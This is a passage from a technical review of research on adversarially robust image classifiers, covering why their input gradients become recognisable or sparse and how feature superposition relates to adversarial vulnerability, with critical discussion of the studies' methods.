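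The result was less favourable for individual images. An image's robustness and alignment were closely correlated on the digits, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to ImageNet classifiers being far from linear. As the gradient penalty grew, the alignment's share of the right-hand side of the bound rose from below 55% to almost 85%, which suggests that the penalty made these networks more linear and so more like the simple case.

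Alignment also does not fully capture what makes a saliency map readable. Etmann and colleagues point out that it depends on how the images are represented. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value and adjusting the network's first bias terms to compensate leaves the classifier's decisions, the distances to its boundaries and its saliency maps unchanged, but the alignment changes because $x$ has changed. Alignment also measures resemblance to the whole image, including the background, whereas the interesting claim about robust models is that their gradients pick out the object.

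### A penalty on the size of the gradient

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, started from the training objective. If the budget is small, the loss is nearly linear within it, and the worst the attacker can do is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

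The norm on the right is the dual of the attacker's norm. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker it is the $\ell_2$ length of the gradient, and against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker it is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. So adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on large input gradients. The ordinary loss puts the decision boundary in the right place, which Helland and VanHoudnos call orientation, and the penalty makes the output change smoothly. TRADES splits similarly, but its penalty covers the gradients of all the class outputs together.

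They hypothesise that recognisable gradients require both orientation and smoothness. They trained seven versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each, they started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a chosen class for 2,048 steps, with no limit on the total change.

- Standard training gave pictures that still looked like the starting noise.
- Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce a standard network's softened predictions. This smooths the output but leaves the boundary roughly where standard training put it. Its pictures had some interesting patterns, but mostly not enough for a viewer to name the class.
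- Two explicit penalties, on the loss gradient and on the gradients of all the outputs, gave recognisable parts, such as a car's tyres or something like a deer's antlers.
- Adversarial training with one-step attacks, adversarial training with PGD and TRADES gave the most recognisable pictures, including a dog, a deer and a truck.

An eighth network, trained using TRADES with a very large weight on the smoothness term, labelled every image "ship". No attack could change its output, so it was perfectly robust, but its gradients were close to zero and meaningless. Robustness alone is therefore not enough to produce readable gradients. The classifier must also be accurate.

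TRADES was the most robust of the useful models, but its pictures were less recognisable than those from the other two versions of adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that the weight on its smoothness term may need more careful tuning. Their evidence consists of pictures from one training run per method, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Pictures generated for the class "horse" also often included a rider, and about a fifth of the horses in the CIFAR-10 training set have one. A recognisable gradient may therefore show things that often appear with an object as well as the object itself, much as a robust model could rely on the brightness of a room.

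The expansion explains why gradients become small and smooth, but not why they resemble the object. A small, smooth gradient could in principle point in a meaningless direction.

### The direction of the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, studied what the direction of the input gradient represents. The "normal" in the title is a vector perpendicular to a surface. The normal of the nearest decision boundary gives the direction of the smallest input change that changes the label, so it describes which pixels matter for the decision. In a linear classifier, the input gradient always points along this normal.

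A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and is linear within each one, so its gradient is constant within a region but can change abruptly between regions. The gradient at a photograph describes the boundary that would exist if the local linear formula held everywhere. If the real boundary lies in another region, the gradient may point in a quite different direction from the one that leads to it. This is why PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, usually beats a single-step attack.

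Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the mismatch. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary and $n$ the normal there. Suppose that moving the image by some distance, up to at least the distance of $x'$, changes the saliency map $g$ by at most $\lambda$ times that distance. Then

$$\|n-g(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For a randomly smoothed network with one layer, they also showed that the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma$. But the general bound doesn't guarantee a better match in robust models. Robust training should reduce $\lambda$, but it also pushes the boundary further away, so the product could rise or fall.

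In at least some networks, adversarial training brings the gradient at an image closer to the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Wang and colleagues searched for that point with several attacks, since finding it exactly is computationally infeasible, and compared the gradients at the two points. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 1.61 for one adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0. Part of this drop may occur simply because robust models have smaller gradients, and two short vectors are close together even if they point in different directions.

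The explanation also suggested using the boundary directly to get better maps from any network. Wang and colleagues proposed two boundary attributions that do this. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead of at the image. The boundary-based integrated gradient averages the gradients along the straight line from that point to the image, then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the image and the boundary point. It adapts integrated gradients, an existing method that usually starts the line at a black image.

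They tested these on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. The table gives the share of each map's attribution that fell inside the box.

| Map | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 ($\ell_2$ budget 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average gradient over noisy copies | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
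| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Differences within the table are more informative than the absolute values, because a box could cover up to 80% of the photograph and even a map of pure noise would have much of its attribution inside. The boundary-based integrated gradient did well, particularly on the robust model, but the boundary-based saliency map was no better than the ordinary one. If matching the normal of the nearest boundary were enough to make gradients readable, using that normal should have helped the standard network most, since its ordinary gradient matches so poorly.

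Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary captures too little and that a good map has to combine several. More basically, a normal to the boundary need not look like the object. In a standard network, the shortest way across the boundary from an image of a dog leads to an adversarial example, the same image with faint static added, and the normal there is that static. The match between gradients and normals therefore explains why a robust model's gradient is more informative about its decisions, but the gradient will show a dog only if the boundary lies in a sensible place.

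Some networks have this match built in. A network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input, so $|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $z$. If the sign of $f$ gives the class, an attacker must move an image $x$ by at least $|f(x)|$ to change the label, so the network is robust by construction and needs no adversarial examples in training. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss based on optimal transport, the problem of pairing the members of two classes to minimize the average distance within pairs.

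They proved that for a network that minimises this loss exactly, the point

$$x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

lies on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. The same gradient also points from $x$ towards its partner in the other class. An attack on a handwritten 0 therefore moves it towards an actual 5, and following the gradient further turns it into one. The result on adversarial examples assumes a gap between the two classes and a small enough margin in the loss, and a real network only approximates the minimum. Still, its gradient maps did better on most automatic tests than more elaborate methods applied to unconstrained networks, and about as well as averaging over noisy copies. Here the loss decides where the boundary goes, and it does so by comparing whole classes of images, which is the part that Wang and colleagues' bound leaves open.

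### Directions in which photographs do not vary

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tried to explain why robust training favours sensible directions. Almost any random array of pixels looks like static, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, stay on the surface, but most leave it and look like noise.

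Split the gradient at $x$ into a part along the surface, $\nabla_{\text{on}}f$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if noise that leaves the surface accounts for little of the output's response to noise in general:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho.$$

When the noise $u$ is Gaussian and very small, the change in the output is the inner product of the noise and the gradient. The ratio then becomes $\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2/\|\nabla f\|^2$, the share of the squared gradient norm that comes from the off-manifold part. If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, this share is 64%. If robust training reduces the off-manifold part to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the share falls to 10%. A plot of the gradient will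 then mostly show the kinds of changes that occur between photographs.

This equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions. The real question is why robust training should reduce one part more than the other, given that the usual attackers can move in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the asymmetry comes from the data. A penalty on the squared gradient splits neatly in two:

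$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2=\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2.$$

A classifier needs some gradient along the surface, because otherwise its output couldn't change between a cat and a dog. Reducing that part of the gradient lowers accuracy. Reducing the part that points off the surface doesn't affect accuracy on the training images, which all lie on it, so the penalty removes that part first. The argument is exact for linear models with a squared loss and a penalty on the weights. The best weight vector is then a weighted sum of the training images, so the gradient is also a combination of those images.

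The claim that removing the off-manifold part of the gradient doesn't reduce accuracy is hard to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn to classify real photographs from nearly invisible, noise-like patterns. If those patterns count as off-manifold, removing them reduces accuracy, which would fit the lower clean accuracy of robust models. If they count as on-manifold, a gradient can lie on the manifold and still look like noise. Real photographs have no sharp boundary between on-manifold and off-manifold patterns, and which case applies depends on how one estimates the manifold.

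Backgrounds also vary between photographs, so a gradient can lie along the surface without picking out the object. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that are independent of it. They proved that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class for every input, contain only signal. Changing an irrelevant background can't change the probability that the picture shows a cat. But if all the cats were photographed in bright rooms, the room is part of the signal, and with many varied classes there may be no distractor at all. Their central hypothesis, which they tested but did not prove, is that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie along the signal.

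For the tests, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training against an $\ell_2$ attacker, and varied the strength of each. Instead of asking viewers, they compared each input gradient with the direction in which the image becomes more probable according to a diffusion model, a type of image generator. An automatic measure of visual similarity supplied the score. Three regimes appeared, whichever method they used:

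- **Weak robustness.** The models are accurate but respond more to random off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. Their gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The response to off-manifold changes has fallen, while the response to on-manifold changes is about the same as before. Accuracy is still good, and the gradients are most similar to the generator's.
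- **Excessive robustness.** The response to on-manifold changes falls too. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less similar again.

The similarity also rose and then fell on a version of ImageNet with small images. An experiment with digits tested the distractor idea by adding the letter "A" to each image as an irrelevant object and putting noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

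This explanation has the most evidence behind it, because it led to a prediction that wasn't obvious and that held across several methods: too much robustness makes the gradients resemble the object less. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a substitute for the ideal classifier.

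### Why some robust models have sparse gradients

Readable maps are often sparse as well, with a few strong pixels and large areas near zero. This sparsity has a separate cause, the shape of the attacker's budget. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based maps, reports earlier work in which networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks were better at emphasising important features, while those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones.

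One linear classifier with four inputs has weights $(1,0,0,0)$, and another has weights $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. Both weight vectors have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. The margin is the amount by which the score favours the right label, and an attacker tries to reduce it.

- An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift every input by 0.1, so the margin falls by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. That is 0.1 for the sparse classifier and 0.2 for the spread-out one.
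- An $\ell_2$ attacker with the same budget reduces the margin by 0.1 times the $\ell_2$ norm, which is 0.1 for both.

Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker thus favours sparse weights, and training against the $\ell_2$ attacker doesn't. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this means for learning in one-layer models. For labels of $\pm1$ and an increasing loss function $h$, the worst-case loss is

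$$h\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big),$$

and a step of gradient descent changes the weight $w_i$ by an amount proportional to $y x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If $y x_i$ averages less than the budget, the feature is weak and the step pushes its weight towards zero, as in Tsipras and colleagues' examples. With a budget of 0.1, a strong feature with an average of 0.4 still gets a push of 0.3 in the right direction. Chalasani and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this precise for groups of features that are independent of the others once the label is known.

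Chalasani and colleagues then looked for the same effect in convolutional networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, where the theorem doesn't apply. They computed attributions with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, another common method, and measured how concentrated they were. In every experiment they found a budget that made the attributions clearly sparser with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

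They also compared adversarial training with $\ell_1$ regularisation, the standard way to get sparse weights, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. The regularisation worked almost as well as adversarial training in one-layer models, but much less well in deep networks of equal accuracy. A deep network can evidently have sparse maps without sparse weights, so the one-layer explanation doesn't directly apply to deep networks.

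Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They consider two classes and the training objective

$$\min_\theta\;\hat R(f_\theta)+\varepsilon\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_\varepsilon(f_\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average loss on clean training examples. The term $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_\varepsilon$ is the farthest an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label, divided by the budget and averaged over the training examples. The last term is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

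The theorem concerns what happens as the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at matching rates. One permitted choice is $n$ hidden units with $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$. For an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the trained networks then approach (or at least some sequence of them does) a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

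$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The integral averages the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient over the data, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large a network's weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. When several classifiers are equally accurate, training against small $\ell_\infty$ attacks selects one whose input gradients have small $\ell_1$ norms. Penalties on the $\ell_1$ norm are well known for producing sparse solutions. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the integral contains the $\ell_2$ norm instead, and the theory doesn't predict sparsity.

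Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane. Inside a central square, they assigned each point one of two labels at random with equal probability, so no boundary there could be more accurate than another. Standard training produced a very wavy boundary through the square. Training against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks produced a short one. The $\ell_\infty$ boundary had stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one coordinate, while the $\ell_2$ boundary was diagonal.

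The theorem covers only two-layer networks. Its objective is a variant of adversarial training that exactly matches the usual one only for certain losses, not including the commonly used cross-entropy loss. The theorem also applies in the limit where the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, while in practice the budget is fixed. The experiments suggest that the effect is more general than the theorem covers.

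In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets in training gave input gradients with smaller $\ell_1$ norms and more entries close to zero. This happened even with small budgets that hardly reduced clean accuracy. A count of small entries can mislead, however, because shrinking the whole gradient also increases it. Lunk and colleagues therefore used Hoyer sparsity as well, which ignores overall size. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries it is

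$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

The weights $(1,0,0,0)$ score 1 and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ score 0. This measure also rose with the budget on both datasets. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, it was about 0.12 after standard training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

These values are still low. A vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers, one for each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image, would score about 0.21. Lunk and colleagues also note that most gradient entries in the ImageNet models are very small but few are exactly zero. These gradients are therefore better described as "sparser" than as "sparse".

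An ablation on CIFAR-10 tested whether the $\ell_\infty$ budget was responsible for the sparsity. Changing the weight decay in ordinary training barely affected Hoyer sparsity. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks changed the network's robustness and the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradients, but sparsity fell slightly as the budget grew. In this experiment, sparsity therefore comes from robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks rather than from robustness in general.

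Lunk and colleagues also plotted gradients of the scores for two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball", on a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network gave noise, while the adversarially trained ones again gave sparser, more structured maps. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that a gradient map that clearly shows a bird may not explain why the network answered "hummingbird", because other classes may give well-structured maps too.

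### How the explanations fit together

Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, gradient penalties and 1-Lipschitz constraints all lead to readable gradients, so no single method is responsible. They all also limit how quickly the output can change with the input, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of robustness from the effect of this smoothness. Neither is enough without accuracy, since the classifier that labels every image a ship is robust and smooth but has no readable gradients.

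Most of the explanations are compatible because they describe different steps. Helland and VanHoudnos's expansion shows that adversarial training penalises the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this penalty mainly removes the parts of the gradient that don't help classify real photographs. Wang and colleagues show that a gradient that changes slowly gives better information about the nearest boundary. The dual norm in the expansion also appears in Lunk and colleagues' limit, and it determines whether the remaining gradient is concentrated in a few pixels or spread out.

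Srinivas and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ training makes gradients more like those of an image generator, and Lunk and colleagues found that it doesn't make them sparser. Gradients can therefore come to resemble the object more without becoming sparser. Confirming this properly would require both measurements on the same networks, trained at matched levels of robustness against each attacker.

Etmann and colleagues' explanation is harder to reconcile with Srinivas and colleagues' results. If a gradient resembles the image because the boundary is far away, pushing the boundary further should keep improving the resemblance, at least while the network stays close to linear. Srinivas and colleagues instead found a peak followed by a decline. However, they compared gradients with the output of a generator, while Etmann and colleagues used the image itself, so both trends could occur in the same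 models. Photographs with large, irrelevant backgrounds would distinguish the two explanations better, because gradients should bring out the background if they align with the whole image and suppress it if they align with the signal. The digit experiment with the added letter supports alignment with the signal, though digits are a very easy case.

The most direct test of the manifold explanation would be to penalise only the off-manifold part of the gradient. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, this alone should make the gradients readable, with almost no loss of accuracy. If accuracy fell noticeably, the penalised directions must have contained patterns that predict labels, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest. If the gradients stayed noisy, readable gradients would also require smoothness along the manifold.

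## Overlapping features inside the network

Input gradients show which pixels affect a network's output, but not how its intermediate layers represent features such as wheels, fur or ears. Engstrom and colleagues' pictures suggested that single units often represent one recognisable thing in a robust network but seldom in a standard one. One proposed reason is that standard networks use the same units to represent several features, and that this overlap also makes them easy to attack.

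### More features than dimensions

Suppose that a layer represents each feature as a direction, and that its activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a very small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a few hidden units and then tries to restore it:

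$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $W^\top W$ is the inner product of directions $i$ and $j$, which measures how much they overlap. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$.

With three features and two hidden units, one good arrangement represents the features as unit vectors at 120° to one another, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Let $b=0$.

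- If only the first feature is present, $x=(1,0,0)$ and $W^\top Wx=(1,-0.5,-0.5)$. The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the output is exactly right.
- If the first two are present, $x=(1,1,0)$ and the output is $(0.5,0.5,0)$. Each feature comes back at half strength.
- If an attacker starts from the first case and raises the other two features by 0.2 each, $x=(1,0.2,0.2)$ and the output is $(0.8,0,0)$. The two small pushes have vanished from the output, but the first feature, which the attacker never touched, has lost a fifth of its strength.

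Superposition causes little interference as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. But an attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary data almost never contain.

The best $\ell_2$ attack on feature $i$ points along row $i$ of $W^\top W$. It shifts the feature's value before the ReLU by the attack budget times the length of that row. The length is 1 without overlap, $\sqrt{1+0.25+0.25} \approx 1.22$ in the triangle, and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ for 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* measured the damage from attacks of this kind and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

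### The interference hypothesis

Gorton and Lewis argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the same interference is a major, and perhaps the main, cause of adversarial examples in real networks. An attacker slightly activates many features that overlap with a target feature. The resulting errors become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can do the same again.

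Overlap between features would explain several earlier findings. Adversarial perturbations would look like noise because the features they activate have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Robust training would reduce accuracy because a network with less overlap has room for fewer features, and it would make units easier to interpret because fewer features share each unit.

Less overlap between features makes readable units possible but doesn't guarantee them, because the feature directions must also line up with the units. For example, two features with directions $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$ are at right angles, so they don't interfere, yet each of the two units responds to both.

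The hypothesis also differs from Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which some patterns in the data are fragile under a given perturbation budget no matter which network uses them. If interference causes the fragility, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features its direction overlaps with.

### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

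Gorton and Lewis tested for cause and effect in both directions between superposition and adversarial vulnerability, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature was present ranged from 100% to 10%, because sparser data lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

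Next they adversarially trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had less superposition than standard ones. In a comparison of one standard and one robust network, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard one. Many robust networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so reduced superposition can't fully explain their robustness, even in the toy setting.

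Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on activations from ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, some standard and some adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately when the number of active features was fixed at 8, 16 or 32.

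Information loss could also explain the better reconstruction, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. A robust network discards information that a standard one keeps, as its lower clean accuracy suggests. If its activations vary in fewer ways, almost any compression method should reconstruct them better, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

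They also counted the active features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack barely changed it. This fits the hypothesis, under which a strong attack should activate many features at once. But attacked images might also activate more features because they are unlike the autoencoder's training data, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped to separate the two explanations.

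### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the hypothesis precise enough to predict individual attacks. In their artificial task, the input contains a group of numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. This let them recompute the correct label after an attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct label. Their linear network compresses the input into a small hidden layer, $h=W_ex$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h$.

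To turn class $j$ into class $k$, an attacker needs to raise $(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\delta$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best change is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

Suppose a network has three classes, one input for each class, and two hidden dimensions. It stores and reads each class along the same direction, which is $(1,0)$ for the first class and $(0,1)$ for the second. If the third direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs in the proportions $(-1,1,0)$, so it doesn't change the third class's input. If the third direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the proportions are $(-1,1,-1.41)$. The largest change is then to the input of the third class, which isn't involved in the mistake, so the attack would look senseless to anyone who couldn't see the hidden layer.

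PGD's perturbations closely matched the theoretical optimum, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 would be a perfect match). With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone doesn't explain the fall, because a network with five hidden units kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

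The formula also explains why an attack on one network can work on another. Rotating the whole hidden space preserves every inner product, so the best attack stays the same. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Coupling the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When neighboring classes in a cycle tended to be active together, training produced almost the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

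Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, a common type of image network. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they compared the change in every uninvolved class's score with the change predicted from the class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. The correlation with two units is high partly because all ten scores are then combinations of the same two numbers and can't change independently.

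A control experiment is less favourable to the hypothesis. Widening the layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't simply come from low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But the network was still almost as easy to fool with most of the overlap removed from its last layer. The remaining vulnerability may come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. The researchers conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

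### Counting effective features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, added up how strongly each dictionary feature was active over many inputs, and divided by the total to get its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

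$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity give $F=4$. If one feature has 97% and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. The researchers define superposition as $F/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the layer. In toy networks with known features, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

They applied the measure to networks trained with PGD at several strengths. The small networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing into two, three or ten classes, and the ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images.

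| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Rose, up to double |
| Small networks, three classes | Rose with weaker training attacks, fell with stronger ones |
| Small networks, ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fell for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
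| ResNet-18, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Rose up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width | Rise in deep layers disappeared, fall in early layers weakened |

Bereska and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much capacity a network has relative to its task. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some features. This could reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes should leave a ResNet-18 little spare capacity. However, they didn't test ImageNet, and some of their own results don't fit the explanation. For example, two-class networks sometimes had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

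The two studies also measured different things. Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error shows how well a fixed number of features can describe the activations, while $F$ depends on how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary. Neither directly measures the angles between features. An increase in $F$ might mean more overlap, or only that the network uses its existing directions more evenly. Sparse autoencoders can also split one real feature into several, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the resulting counts only to compare networks measured in the same way.

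Still, robustness and the number of effective features rose together in many of these networks, which rules out the simple version of the hypothesis unless the measure is badly wrong. This result also weakens the claim that robust networks are easier to interpret because they contain fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may instead replace uninterpretable shortcuts with features closer to human ones, but they didn't measure interpretability.

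### Does robust training drop the fragile features?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, the patterns that predict labels only on clean inputs. Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop these features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to represent.

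Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its column of $W$ was shorter than 0.01. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to make them robust, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

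That is a very clean result, but it supports the proposed mechanism less than it seems to. Elimadi measures superposition as

$$\Phi=\|W\|_F^2/20,$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all 100 columns. If every column has length 1, $\Phi$ is 5. Setting 70 columns to zero reduces it to 1.5, whatever happens to the angles between the other 30. The last link in the chain, from fewer features to less superposition, is therefore true by definition and not something the experiment discovered. Gorton and Lewis used the same measure in their toy networks, so some of the reduction they saw may also come from dropped or shrunken features. The average overlap over all pairs has the same problem, since a dropped feature contributes only zeros. Whether the surviving features overlap less is a separate question, which would require the angles between them.

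The choice of 6.0 and 0.2 also accounts for much of the result. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a weak one, so losing it adds about 900 times as much squared error. In the sparsest data, a typical input has about three active strong features, each with a value near 5.7, and a length of nearly 10. The attacker's budget is 10% of the average length, or almost 1, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. An attack several times larger than a feature can easily obscure it, so a network trained on such attacks gains little by keeping it. Tsipras and colleagues' weak coordinates lost their weight for a similar reason.

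The task doesn't involve labels either, so none of the 100 features is "useful but non-robust" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense; they are only faint. Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, adversarial training dropped more features than standard training did, even though all 100 had the same distribution. Some features being non-robust by nature therefore can't explain the difference.

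The claim that dropped features interfere more than kept ones has a more basic problem, because the paper defines its interference matrix as $WW^\top$. With 20 dimensions and 100 features, this is a 20 × 20 matrix whose rows correspond to hidden dimensions, not to kept or dropped features. The overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. The mistake may be only in the text and not in the code. But Elimadi also normalised $W$ before computing the overlaps. Rescaling a column shorter than 0.01 to length 1 can magnify tiny residual values, so the measured interference of a dropped feature may be mostly a chance result of training.

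In toy networks, adversarial training plausibly removes features that are small compared with the attack, even when a standard network has room for them. To test this in an image classifier, researchers would need to measure the robustness of features separately from their size.

### Simpler representations and smaller circuits

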